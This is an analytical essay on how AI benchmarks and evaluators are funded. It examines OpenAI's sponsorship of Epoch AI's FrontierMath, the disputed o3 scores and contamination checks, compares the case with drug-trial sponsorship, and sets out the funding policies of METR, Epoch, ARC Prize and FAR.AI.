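Reading (b) looks weaker than it did from Epoch's accounts alone. Epoch's largest donor was paying for benchmarks of comparable cost in the same summer, so a grant for FrontierMath would not have been unusually large. It is still unknown whether any donor wanted a mathematics test then, and whether it would have decided as quickly as OpenAI did.

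Funders' total budgets are reassuring about reading (c), that nobody else can keep paying as costs rise. Smith reports that Coefficient Giving is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026. The $18 million yearly bill in the earlier example would be less than 1% of that. One more generation would raise the bill to about $73 million, or nearly 4%, and the benchmark would then compete seriously for money with malaria treatment and the foundation's other causes.

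This funding is vulnerable because so much of it depends on the priorities of one foundation, Coefficient Giving. Governments could reduce this dependence, but so far they have paid for few hard tests that outsiders can use. If Coefficient Giving lost interest, Epoch's other listed donors would have to give far more than they do now to make up the difference. Developers would then be the obvious replacement, even though other institutions could afford to pay.

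## A sponsored benchmark against none at all

Foundations and governments could afford most hard benchmarks, but none of them may want to fund a particular builder's test. If a developer offers to, the builder has to decide whether a sponsored test is better than none. The credibility argument for having no test is that developers that pay get access, that access makes the scores doubtful, and that a test with doubtful scores fails its purpose. The first claim is wrong as a general rule, the second is reasonable but hard to check, and the third goes too far.

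### What a sponsor gets

"Access" is a loose word for several advantages, and a sponsor can have some of them without the others.

| What a sponsor may get | Where it comes from | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|
| Sight of the questions or solutions | Contract | OpenAI has most of both |
| Ownership | Contract | OpenAI owns the problems it commissioned |
| Control over disclosure | Contract | Epoch needed permission to name OpenAI |
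| Influence on what is tested | Partly money, partly contract | OpenAI gave technical advice, but nothing public shows that it chose topics |
| The builder's hope of further work | Money | OpenAI has hired Epoch repeatedly |

A benchmark builder can refuse to give a sponsor access to the questions, ownership, or control over disclosure, and still be paid. In July 2025, xAI paid Epoch to test its model Grok 4 and supplied usage credits. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch signed no non-disclosure agreement and kept complete editorial independence. It published a score of 2% on Tier 4, although technical errors had affected 8 of the 48 problems. xAI was paying for an evaluation, which costs much less than a new benchmark, but the deal shows that a developer can pay without getting special terms.

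Even a strict contract can't keep the questions entirely secret, because a builder usually has to send them to a developer's servers to test its model. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that Epoch ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website after technical trouble with its usual method. The text of the 20 problems that Epoch withholds from OpenAI must therefore have passed through OpenAI's systems. The solutions did not, and there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI looked at the text. Other developers also receive the questions when Epoch tests models on their servers, whether or not they sponsor anything. For one model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, Epoch reduced the risk by using another company's servers. A sponsor like OpenAI differs in that it has solutions and can run the test as often as it likes without the builder knowing.

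Even if everyone trusts the scores, a developer's ownership of a benchmark can make them harder for outsiders to interpret. In a comment on the forum post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, a mathematician who wrote problems for the benchmark pointed out that OpenAI's exclusive deal presumably stops Epoch from publishing problems once every leading model can solve them. Those problems would help outsiders understand what a given score means.

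A developer's influence over a benchmark's subject is harder to remove by contract. A developer that chooses which proposals to fund can shape the subject without a clause about topics, and it will probably prefer a subject in which it expects its models to improve. Epoch AI says in *What is Epoch* that its main criterion for choosing a benchmark is whether it will improve the public's understanding of where AI is heading. That is a good criterion, but a builder with several ideas that meet it will tend to choose one that has funding.

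A contract cannot stop a benchmark builder from hoping for more commissions. In *Work with our experts*, Epoch AI advertises benchmark development as a service and cites the OpenAI commission as an example. A builder in that position might hesitate to publish a result that embarrasses its client, but Epoch published one in April 2025, while it was still preparing Tier 4 for OpenAI.

### The two scores for o3

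OpenAI announced in December 2024 that o3 had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath. Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* that Epoch tested the model after its public release and got about 10%.

The gap is poor evidence that OpenAI had trained o3 on the answers. OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 problems in Epoch's April test, so if o3 had memorised those solutions, the released version would probably have done well on that test too. Differences between the two tests explain the gap better.

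OpenAI tested an earlier version of o3 than the one it released. According to Gülen, OpenAI described the released version as "tuned for speed".

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said at the announcement that o3's score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", which let a model do far more computation before it answers. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* therefore calls the figure a likely upper bound. Epoch suggests that OpenAI may also have used a better scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its work. Epoch's own token limit may have lowered the score it measured for o3. It raised the limit tenfold in November 2025 because models increasingly exceeded it. The limit is now a million tokens per problem, so o3 probably had about 100,000.

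Unless the original problems were changed substantially, the difference in problem sets can't fully explain why o3 scored 25.2% in OpenAI's test and 10% in Epoch's. OpenAI used the 180 problems that existed in November 2024, whereas Epoch used a later set of 290. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means that o3 solved about 45. If those 45 were all in the later set, o3 would have scored 16% there even if it had failed every other problem. Epoch had made ten problems public and left them out of the 290. If all ten were among the 45, the minimum would still be 12%.

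Something similar happened with o3-mini, a smaller model. OpenAI reported a FrontierMath score of 32%, and Epoch got 11%. Glazer explained that OpenAI had let the model reason for far longer than users could. The contributing mathematician who complained about exclusivity was unimpressed that a question as simple as how well a model does on the benchmark had answers that differed threefold.

Both scores are useful, since OpenAI's was closer to what it could get from its model at great expense and Epoch's was closer to what a customer would get. But only OpenAI could produce the first kind, because no other developer had the problems. When Chen announced the o3 result, he contrasted it with scores below 2% for every model then on offer. This compared an unreleased model with a very large computing budget to competitors' products in ordinary settings. Google could not have responded with a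 score from its own best internal system. Exclusive access therefore helped OpenAI make a flattering comparison even if nobody cheated.

In January 2025 the economist Paul Romer wrote in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that OpenAI was certainly not going to let Glazer assess o3 independently. Epoch's assessment, published three months later and unfavourable to OpenAI, counts against that prediction. Romer was right in a narrower sense, because the April score covered all 290 problems rather than only those whose solutions OpenAI lacked.

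### Problems that OpenAI could not see

The problems that Epoch withholds provide a better test for contamination. On Tier 4, Epoch has published the comparison for two earlier OpenAI models as well as GPT-5.4 Pro, all before the correction of June 2026:

| Model | Solved of the 28 OpenAI has | Solved of the 20 Epoch withholds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, two runs combined | 3 (11%) | 5 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 5 (18%) | 10 (50%) |
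| GPT-5.4 Pro | 7 (25%) | 11 (55%) |

All three models did worse on the problems in OpenAI's copy than on the others, the opposite of what would be expected if OpenAI had trained them on that copy. Epoch AI fairly summed up the GPT-5.2 Pro result as "no evidence of over-fitting". But the three results are not independent, because related models attempted the same 48 problems.

If the two groups of problems were equally hard and access made no difference, a gap as unlikely as GPT-5.2 Pro's would occur only about 3% of the time (by Fisher's exact test). Training on the answers would push the gap in the other direction. A plausible explanation is that the withheld problems are easier, in which case OpenAI's models could have benefited from access without this appearing in the comparison.

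Testing a competitor's model on the same two groups would help. If, hypothetically, a Google model solved 50% of the withheld problems but only 5% of the others, GPT-5.2 Pro's 18% would look suspiciously high. If the Google model also solved 18% of the others, there would be little reason to worry. Epoch's announcements of these results do not give such a breakdown for any competitor.

Competitors' overall scores are mildly reassuring. GPT-5 Pro beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on Tier 4 by one problem, a difference Epoch AI noted was not statistically significant. Google's next model, Gemini 3 Pro, held the record of 19% until GPT-5.2 Pro reached 31%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. So OpenAI's access did not keep its models permanently ahead, though they might have scored lower without it.

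GPT-5.4 Pro's opposite result on Tiers 1–3 could easily be due to chance. Romer also objected that the withheld problems in those tiers are not really withheld, because OpenAI has the problem statements and could even pay the original writers for the solutions. This objection doesn't apply to Tier 4.

These comparisons can't show whether OpenAI used the benchmark to choose between experimental models. Doing so would favor models that are good at FrontierMath-style problems in general, so their scores should rise on both groups. McAleese denied that the data had guided the development of o1 and o3, but that denial doesn't cover the models in the table. The contributing mathematician thought OpenAI was probably using the test this way, "at least indirectly". Neither offered evidence that an outsider could check.

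If OpenAI did select models this way, their FrontierMath scores would still be accurate in one sense, because the models really would be better at such problems. But they might not have improved as much at the rest of mathematics.

There is no direct evidence of cheating, and Glazer thought OpenAI had no incentive to lie about its internal scores, presumably because he expected lies to come out. Romer replied that a technology company can profit from a lie that lasts only long enough to give it an unbeatable lead, since customers may then have nowhere else to go. His argument seems too confident about AI, where several developers have held the lead in turn, but it is a good reason not to treat a developer's reputation as a substitute for checking.

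In a discussion that began with a call for independent tests, Jason Rute, an AI researcher who works on mathematical proof, asked why OpenAI's early access to FrontierMath should make people trust developers less (Ericson and Rute (2025), in *Open open benchmarks*). Developers could already train on older public benchmarks, and people had loosely trusted them when they said they tried not to. Part of the answer is that every developer can see a public test, whereas only OpenAI had access to this one. Rute acknowledged his own conflicts of interest and expected the o3 result to more or less hold up.

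### The comparison with drug trials

Medical researchers have much more data on sponsorship. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* describes an analysis of 48 papers by Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. Industry-sponsored studies were more likely than others to report that a treatment worked and to conclude that it was beneficial. In 2017 Cochrane combined 75 studies that compared more than 8,000 trials, and its results were the same as or similar to those of earlier reviews, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

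*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that the results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials funded by industry alone (92%), compared with 85 of 106 with mixed funding (80%). The odds of a favourable result were 2.9 times as high when industry paid for everything. This doesn't prove that the money changed the results, since companies may prefer to pay alone for trials they expect to succeed. Both groups had some industry money, so the comparison cannot show what would have happened without any.

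Sponsorship can also affect the interpretation of results more than the measurement. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reports that animal studies of statins, a class of cholesterol-lowering drugs, found larger benefits when they had no industry sponsor. Yet 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies (95%) drew conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of 28 others (75%). With so few studies, the difference in conclusions could be due to chance. But it resembles the o3 announcement, in which the score may well have been genuine but the comparison with competitors was misleading.

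Drug trials are only a loose analogy for benchmarks. A drug company often designs its own trial and chooses what to compare its drug with. Epoch gives every developer's model the same problems and can publish the scores without asking OpenAI, so a benchmark sponsor has less room to shape the result. But a developer that has the questions can adjust its model before the official test, while a drug company can't find out in advance how each patient will respond and adjust the drug accordingly.

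There are also far too few commissioned frontier benchmarks to measure an average effect, so it would be a mistake to apply the medical percentages to them. The medical evidence supports the more modest conclusion that a sponsor can get favourable publications without anyone falsifying data. It also gives some support to using sponsored work with caution, since industry paid for hundreds of the most cited trials and researchers evidently still read them.

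Funding disclosures often omit the most useful information, which is what the sponsor did. In a sample of 192 trials that compared statins with other drugs, including other statins, 95 declared industry funding, but only 20 of these described the sponsor's role (*Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*). Epoch's first acknowledgement of OpenAI also didn't describe what OpenAI had done.

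### How much doubt is too much

People still use FrontierMath despite its sponsor. Our World in Data, which charts global trends, publishes the scores with a note that OpenAI funded the benchmark and that OpenAI's models are among those tested. According to Epoch AI, Google DeepMind commissioned it in 2026 to evaluate DeepMind's "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath. A competitor probably would not have done this if it thought OpenAI's ownership had made the test worthless.

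So doubt seems to reduce a benchmark's value rather than remove it. Whether a builder should accept sponsorship then depends on how much doubt reduces that value and how likely an independent version would be. Here is a simple example in which all the numbers are invented.

Suppose a fully trusted benchmark is worth 100, with 60 coming from the scores of other developers' models and 40 from the scores of the sponsor's.

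1. **Only the sponsor's scores lose value.** Readers doubt the sponsor's results, which halves their value from 40 to 20. The other 60 is unaffected, because none of those developers has seen the questions. The sponsored test is worth 60 + 20 = 80.
2. **The alternative is uncertain.** If the builder refuses the money, an independent funder may pay for a test worth 100, with probability p. The expected value of refusing is 100p. This is more than 80 only if p is above 0.8, so the builder should accept sponsorship unless it is at least 80% confident of finding another funder.
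3. **Doubt spreads.** Perhaps readers also suspect that the sponsor chose topics that suit its models, or that the builder is too friendly with it. If this reduces the value of the other scores by 30%, they are worth 42. The sponsored test is then worth 42 + 20 = 62, and the threshold falls to 0.62.
4. **The independent money comes late.** Suppose the test would be useful for 18 months if released now, and the other funder would take 6 months longer. Models keep improving in the meantime, so the late test saturates on the same date and is useful for only 12 months. It is worth 100 × 12/18, or about 67. With doubt spreading as in step 3, refusing is better only if 67p is greater than 62, which puts the threshold at 0.93.

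The general formula is:

threshold = [60 × (1 − b) + 40 × (1 − a)] / [100 × (1 − D/L)]

Here, a is the share of value that the sponsor's scores lose, b is the share that the other scores lose, D is the delay and L is the useful life. A threshold above 1 means that sponsorship is the better choice even if independent money is certain to arrive. This happens if the delay is 6 months and doubt affects only the sponsor's scores, because the sponsored test is then worth 80 and the delayed one 67.

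The delay matters because hard benchmarks don't last long. The first private Tier 4 set dates from July 2025. About 14 months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* announced a score of 98% on the corrected version. With a useful life of 14 months instead of 18, a 6-month delay would raise the threshold in step 4 from 0.93 to about 1.09.

The calculation assumes that a benchmark is equally valuable in every month of its life and that a later builder would write questions of the same difficulty. A builder who used the extra 6 months to write harder questions might lose much less. The first months could also be the most valuable, if the best models pass every other test. Nobody has measured these values for a real benchmark, so the example mainly shows which facts matter.

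### Objections to accepting the money

**Doubtful scores can mislead people.** The example treats them as less informative, but a score that readers wrongly believe can be worse than no score. If the sponsor's results are worth −20 instead of +20 and the other scores keep their full value, the test is worth 40, and the threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.4.

FrontierMath misled some well-informed people. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had told *Science* that it would be "game over for mathematicians" if AI got anywhere on the problems. After o3's score and the news about OpenAI, he wrote that he had been tricked and called the affair a publicity stunt. Rute thought Buzzard was right to feel tricked, because about a quarter of the problems turned out to be at olympiad or undergraduate level.

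Glazer was surprised too. When OpenAI announced the 25% score, he expected o3 to win an easy gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*. The post's author, a former silver medallist, later tried o3-mini, whose reported FrontierMath score was even higher, and found it worse at competition problems than he had been in ninth grade. He put this down mainly to FrontierMath requiring only short answers, while olympiad problems require proofs.

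These complaints are fair, but most of them are about how Epoch designed and described the test. A foundation could have paid for the same short-answer questions, and readers would have overestimated the models in the same way. Developer money brought in a sponsor with a reason to publicise the most impressive figure, and a contract kept that sponsor's role quiet until it publicised the figure. It would therefore be too harsh to attribute the whole misunderstanding to developer money.

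**Sponsorship may deter contributors.** Some mathematicians don't want to help a developer improve its models, and others may stay away from a project that has misled their colleagues. If their absence makes the whole test 10% worse, its value falls from 80 to 72 and the threshold becomes 0.72.

A builder without a sponsor can lose contributors as well, because it may have to pay them less or nothing. Rute noted that mathematicians disagree about whether unpaid work on a benchmark is admirable or exploitative. He also recalled that he couldn't find anyone to translate an existing test into another proof language, and was told that a team should be paid to do it properly. The strength of this objection to sponsorship therefore depends on whether more good contributors object to the sponsor than to low or no pay, and nobody seems to have asked them.

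Sponsorship may crowd out independent benchmarks. Once a developer has paid for a prominent benchmark, foundations may decide the subject is covered. The builder may stop looking for other funders, and the few suitable experts may have no time for a second project.

The worked example already includes part of this loss. It assumes that accepting sponsorship means giving up the independent version, which is the worst case for that one test, but it leaves out the effect on later tests. If accepting the money now reduces the chance of an independent successor by 30 percentage points, and that successor would be worth 100, the expected loss is 30. That reduces the sponsored test's effective value from 80 to 50, so refusing is better whenever p is above 0.5. For a builder that expects to need funding many times, this could easily be the most important consideration.

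Donors could give less to a benchmark builder that accepts a developer's money. Meeri, a commenter on the donation platform Manifund, argued that it was backwards to treat Epoch's secret commissioned work as a reason to give Epoch more money. If many donors agreed, the builder would become more dependent on developers.

Epoch's largest donor gave it bigger general grants after the dispute than before, and a foundation paid for the pilot of its next mathematics benchmark. The dispute may also have encouraged competition. Lars Ericson, who started the discussion in *Open open benchmarks*, urged mathematicians to design tests without non-disclosure agreements, and Buzzard was already working on his own test. Rute pointed out that the trading firm XTX was paying mathematicians to write similar problems for an AI competition and had a $9 million grant fund for benchmarks and related work.

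But Epoch is an unusually well-connected organisation. Donors might have told a smaller group that wanted to build a research-level mathematics test in 2025 that FrontierMath had already filled the gap, and there would probably be no public record of it. There is good evidence that donors did not abandon Epoch, but only weak evidence about whether they overlooked other groups.

### Money without exclusive access

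The builder can ask the developer to pay without receiving the questions, owning them or controlling what the builder discloses. The xAI evaluation worked this way on a small scale, and Epoch's sale of verifiers on equal terms comes close. This arrangement is an alternative to both a sponsor with privileged access and an uncertain search for independent money.

Suppose readers still discount such a sponsor's scores slightly, because the builder may hope for another contract. If the discount is 10% and other developers' scores keep their full value, the test is worth 60 + 36 = 96. The builder can ask for these terms first and accept the usual ones, worth 80, if the developer refuses. If the developer agrees with probability r, the expected value is 96r + 80(1 − r), or 80 + 16r, which is more than 80 for any r above zero.

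Negotiation takes time, though. If it uses one month of an 18-month useful life, the builder keeps only 17/18 of that value, and asking is then worthwhile if r is above about 0.29. A builder could avoid most of the delay by deciding its terms before approaching anyone.

A developer would have reasons to fund a benchmark even without getting its own copy of the problems. It would still get a demanding test that its competitors couldn't train on, and it could learn its score before launching a model. Epoch AI reports that it had early access to GPT-5.4 and tested it on FrontierMath, and a developer doesn't need a copy of the problems for that kind of testing. However, the developer would lose the ability to run the test privately on hundreds of experimental models. Some developers might refuse for that reason, and others might refuse because they don't want outsiders handling unreleased models.

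If a developer insists on seeing the questions, the builder could show them after the test. Joseph Myers, who was in the same discussion as Ericson and Rute, preferred competitions in which the organisers run the models offline, on problems that are used only once and never given to the people building the AI. A developer could pay for a round of this kind of test and receive the problems when everyone else does. Writing new problems for each round would cost the builder more, but no sponsor could practise on them first.

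Even under these terms, funding gives the developer some influence. It can decline to fund a subject in which its models do badly, and the builder may still want to please it. Several sponsors or an independent board that chooses the subjects would help with both problems. But the credibility argument justifies refusing the money only if the developer won't pay without exclusive access, and a builder has to ask to find that out.

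## How evaluators have explained their funding choices

Organisations that test AI models have different policies on taking money from developers. METR refuses payment from them, Epoch AI sells them work on stated conditions, the ARC Prize Foundation accepts their donations, and the research nonprofit FAR.AI charges them but limits the share of its income they can supply. All four have published their reasons.

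### METR takes free usage but no cash

METR, which tests what AI agents can do on their own and reviews developers' claims about safety, relies on donations. It argues that independent funding lets it pursue the research it considers most promising and helps keep that research accurate. It also refuses gifts "made by or at the direction of" employees of frontier developers, so an engineer at Anthropic can't avoid the rule by asking a charitable fund to send the money. METR was previously open to gifts from employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

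METR still has some indirect links to developers. One of its donors is Schmidt Sciences, whose co-founder Eric Schmidt invested in Anthropic. METR also receives money from pooled funds, and its rule doesn't obviously cover a developer's employee who gives to such a fund without choosing the recipient. METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose the rest in the assessments they affect. Disclosure seems enough for links this distant.

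The policy makes hiring harder. METR needs researchers who could otherwise work for developers, and on its *Careers* page it promises base salaries competitive with those at top AI labs. METR has said that fundraising limits its recruiting to some degree, especially as developers' pay rises. That limit has probably loosened, since METR reports on its *Updates* page about $71 million in commitments over the six months to August 2026, roughly three times Coefficient Giving's largest grant to Epoch.

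So an evaluator can refuse developers' money and still grow. But METR works on catastrophic risks, which many of its donors care deeply about, and the builder of a mathematics test couldn't count on the same support. That builder has less need to match developers' salaries, though, because most of its question writers are academics who work for a fee.

### Whether free usage creates a dependence

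METR's free usage is worth a lot of money. METR (2026) disclosed that in March an attacker stole one of its access keys and, over three weeks, used up about $600,000 worth of credits that a developer had given it. That equals the entire computing grant Coefficient Giving made to Epoch in July. METR didn't notice the theft sooner partly because its own tests use so many credits, and partly because it wasn't paying for them and so had no natural limit on spending.

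At the attacker's rate, a year's usage would cost about $10.4 million. METR's own usage could cost much more or much less. But an organisation with $71 million in new commitments could probably buy a good deal of usage if developers stopped providing it for free, though it would have less left for staff.

METR would find it much harder to replace access to unreleased models and to models' hidden reasoning, which developers don't sell to the public. METR's *Featured Research* page lists 22 assessments of models and of developers' safety work, and labels 19 as partnerships with companies. The other three cover Chinese models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, which METR could test without the developers' help because anyone can download them. Access has also depended on developers' goodwill. In a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said that evaluators needed formal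 access commitments and that it did not yet have any.

This dependence seems to have affected what METR publishes. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which METR says it tried not to invite "salient comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety". According to a reader's comment below the report, METR acknowledged in a footnote that a company could leave the process silently at any time, and that METR had set a "relatively high bar" for objecting to redactions. METR stands by its conclusions.

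The main purpose of a benchmark is to compare companies, so a benchmark whose builder avoided doing that would fail. Epoch took OpenAI's money and still published a score for o3 that was less than half of OpenAI's own figure. It could do this because o3 was on public sale by then and OpenAI had no veto. Whether an evaluator takes a developer's money is therefore a poor guide to how freely it can publish. It may matter more whether the developer can withdraw something the evaluator needs.

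Refusing cash doesn't satisfy every critic either. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a central role for METR in overseeing advanced AI. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, then questioned METR's ties to people and investors connected with Anthropic. METR's staff includes former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Rules about donations can't remove such ties, and an evaluator that hired nobody from the industry would lose much of its expertise.

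The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, has a slightly looser rule. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI took no compensation for its audit of Google DeepMind and refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives. But AVERI does accept gifts from the developers' other employees, according to Kahn's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). This exception could become important if Anthropic's staff give away as much as they have promised.

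### Epoch AI accepts payment on conditions

Epoch AI lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic among its clients from 2024 to 2026. Most of its work for them was on benchmarks and model evaluations, and it also worked with Google DeepMind on a joint report. The list gives no prices, and Epoch may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000.

Before accepting a partner, Epoch considers whether the project will improve its understanding of AI and whether the partner will make decisions that affect where AI is heading. It also considers whether it can publish the work and keep full editorial independence, whether it can learn from the partner, and whether the price is good. Epoch commits to disclosing any sponsorship or data access agreement with industry.

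Epoch has a good reason for charging at least as much as consultants, since otherwise its donors would be subsidising OpenAI. The profits go towards public research, but Epoch doesn't say how large they are, so it is unclear how much that research depends on developer clients. Epoch could give up these clients without much harm if the profits are small, but it has a strong reason to keep them happy if the profits are large. Epoch says that most of its funding comes from grants and donations, which makes it more likely that the profits are small.

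#### Whether the conditions would have prevented the 2024 terms

The partnership criteria alone would have changed little, because they don't mention who owns a benchmark and they treat access as something to disclose rather than to share equally. Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, went further in June 2025. In Epoch AI's description of its mission, he conceded that OpenAI being the only company with access had "diminished confidence" in the FrontierMath results for its models, and he made several promises about future benchmarks.

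| FrontierMath in 2024 | Partnership criteria | Sevilla's promises |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI owns the problems | Allowed | Epoch keeps ownership |
| Only OpenAI gets the problems and most solutions | Allowed if disclosed | Equitable access for AI companies |
| Epoch needs permission to name OpenAI | Conflicts with the commitment to disclose | No release without naming the funders |
| Epoch tells only contributors who ask about the funding | Not covered | Epoch tells all contributors |

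Sevilla's promises would therefore have ruled out the most damaging terms. It is less clear whether OpenAI would have paid for FrontierMath without those terms. Nothing forces Epoch to keep the promises, and they don't appear among the partnership criteria on its funders page, where a developer considering a commission would most likely look.

Epoch's record since then is fairly good. Tier 4 came out a month later with OpenAI still the only company with access, but Sevilla had said in advance that this would happen. Open Problems meets the new conditions because Epoch owns it and offers every company the same access. FrontierMath Erdős is less clear because Epoch named no funder when it announced the benchmark. If general grants paid for it, there may have been no particular sponsor to name, but Epoch could have removed the doubt by saying so in one sentence.

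In 2025, Sevilla was also hesitant about testing unreleased models, because a non-disclosure agreement might stop Epoch from sharing what it learned. Epoch has since tested GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra before their release, so it evidently found acceptable terms.

### ARC Prize accepts donations from several developers

The ARC Prize Foundation builds ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that people can solve but that are difficult for AI models. François Chollet, who created the series, and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded the organisation. According to ARC Prize's *Contribute to Open AI Progress*, they were its only funders in 2024, when a team of two ran it.

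In December 2024, ARC Prize tested o3 for OpenAI and joined the livestream in which the company announced the model. OpenAI promoted o3 with its results on ARC Prize's benchmark, which the benchmark's builders had funded themselves, as well as on FrontierMath, which OpenAI had paid for. As the ARC Prize case shows, a developer can get valuable publicity from a benchmark without sponsoring it.

ARC-AGI-2 was due in March 2025, when early results put even expensive systems such as o3 at only 10–20%. The first donations from developers came later. On 4 November, ARC Prize (2025) announced that five developers were sponsoring ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games. So ARC Prize had produced a test that the best models mostly failed before it took developer money. But ARC-AGI-2's puzzles don't require a specialist to solve, so this is only weak evidence about benchmarks like FrontierMath, whose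 main expense is expert labour.

The developers' money was meant to pay for more and better games, the software to run them, and wider use by researchers. ARC Prize didn't say in the announcement how much the five companies gave, or what it would cost to build the games and test them on people. Without those figures, outsiders can't judge whether other donors could have paid. YC Tier List's *ARC Prize Foundation* lists xAI and Google among the donors, but it is a third-party start-up directory and a weak source.

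ARC Prize doesn't argue that it had no alternative to developers' money. It argues that the money has no effect on the scores. Under the testing policy of ARC Prize, sponsors cannot:

- see private tasks or future designs,
- influence what it tests or how,
- delay or edit results.

Anyone on the evaluator's staff or board with an interest in a developer must disclose it and stay out of decisions about that developer's models. Three outside academics review the methods but not each result. No test run may cost more than $10,000, regardless of who made the model.

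Outsiders can check for some kinds of sponsor influence. For example, ARC Prize promises to publish results for an unreleased model within 30 days of its public release, so outsiders would notice if a sponsor's results were late. They can't check whether a sponsor's wishes influenced the design of a game in the benchmark.

The policy also conflicts with the donation page. It denies sponsors "any special influence" over the development of benchmarks, but ARC Prize offers selected donors a place in advisory groups "contributing to next-gen benchmark criteria". Large donors may also be invited to join the board. Parts of the page predate the developers' donations, so ARC Prize may never have meant this offer for them. It should still say so, because helping to set the criteria for a future benchmark could be worth more to a developer than seeing a few tasks early.

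ARC Prize lists the investment firm a16z as a donor but gives its contribution as "Undisclosed". Logan Kilpatrick, who leads product work on Google's AI Studio, gave $5,000 and endorsed the foundation on its website. METR would have had to return that gift. A ban is easier to apply than judging each donor separately, though a sum this small is unlikely to influence anyone.

#### Keeping the tasks secret

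ARC Prize has to send its "semi-private" tasks to developers' servers when it tests their models. It requires the developers to agree not to keep the data, and it reserves another set of tasks for a few trusted parties. It also compares scores on the public and semi-private tasks. Developers can practise on the public ones, so models usually do better on them. If the gap narrows, the semi-private tasks may have leaked.

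This check needs care with ARC-AGI-3 because its public tasks are harder than its semi-private ones, so models should already do better on the semi-private set. A leak of the semi-private tasks would widen that gap, while practice on the public tasks would narrow it. If both happened, the gap might hardly change.

ARC Prize expects some leakage over time and plans to release a new version roughly every year, though it had originally hoped that ARC-AGI-3 would last at least three years. The shorter schedule makes sense, but it means ARC Prize must find money for a new benchmark about once a year. A developer that donates repeatedly may gain more influence than one that donates once.

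### FAR.AI limits what it can earn from developers

FAR.AI is a nonprofit, but it sells consulting to developers. According to *We are committed to transparency*, it charges them market rates where practical, and they may supply at most 10% of its annual revenue. The limit includes money from charities acting on a developer's behalf.

Under a limit of 10% of total income, an organisation needs nine dollars of other income for every dollar it accepts from developers. A builder would need almost $5 million a year in other income before a developer could cover a $550,000 benchmark, the amount South Korea's ministry gave for SOOHAK.

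Epoch hoped to raise about $3.4 million for the year starting in October 2024. If it had raised that much from sources other than developers, FAR.AI's rule would have let it accept about $378,000 from developers, slightly less than the middle estimate of FrontierMath's cost ($403,000). Epoch could have stayed within the limit by spreading the payments over two years or finding a second sponsor. If FrontierMath cost closer to the high estimate of $1.14 million, Epoch would have needed far more money from other sources to stay within the limit.

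A limit on income from developers makes losing a client less damaging to an evaluator. It doesn't prevent exclusive access, since a developer could provide well under 10% of the evaluator's income and still own every question. It is also little use to an ordinary commercial evaluator, which gets most of its income from customers. Such a firm could limit each developer's share, but the developers would still have some interests in common.

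### Shared standards

Evaluators have begun to write their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, planned to release a standard for independent evaluations at its launch event, which had speakers from METR, AVERI, RAND and Transluce. METR says it contributed to a standard called AEF-1, which is probably the same one. But in September 2026, NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* described a field with no uniform rules, in which developers have much more power than evaluators.

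*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that official standards call for independent review in general terms but offer little guidance on how to secure it. The paper considers this a particular problem in frontier AI, where evaluations are expensive and often require privileged access.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators and developers agree in advance on access, the handling of confidential information, conflicts of interest and legal protection. It also recommends that evaluators be able to ask for more access if they find something unexpected. The paper warns against giving developers too much control over evaluators' notes, and it suggests rotation to stop the two from becoming too close.

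Most of this applies well to benchmarks. For instance, a builder could settle ownership, disclosure and access before hiring its first mathematician. Rotation is harder to apply, because a new builder each year would probably write questions of a different difficulty, which would make progress hard to track. Rotating the people who choose and review the questions would be less disruptive.

None of these rules settles who should pay. In September 2026, six technology companies signed a White House document pledging to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) notes that questions about funding, access and reporting remained open. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model".

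Developers could be required to pay for evaluations without choosing whom they pay. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund, because small evaluators can easily come to depend on a single company. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) also separates the payer from the evaluator, and it treats collecting the money, allocating it, and selecting qualified evaluators as distinct problems.

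Selection is the hardest of these to get right. If developers pay into a fund but each still picks its own evaluator, evaluators will compete to please developers. A fund for benchmarks would also need someone independent to choose the subjects, because the contributing developers may share weaknesses.

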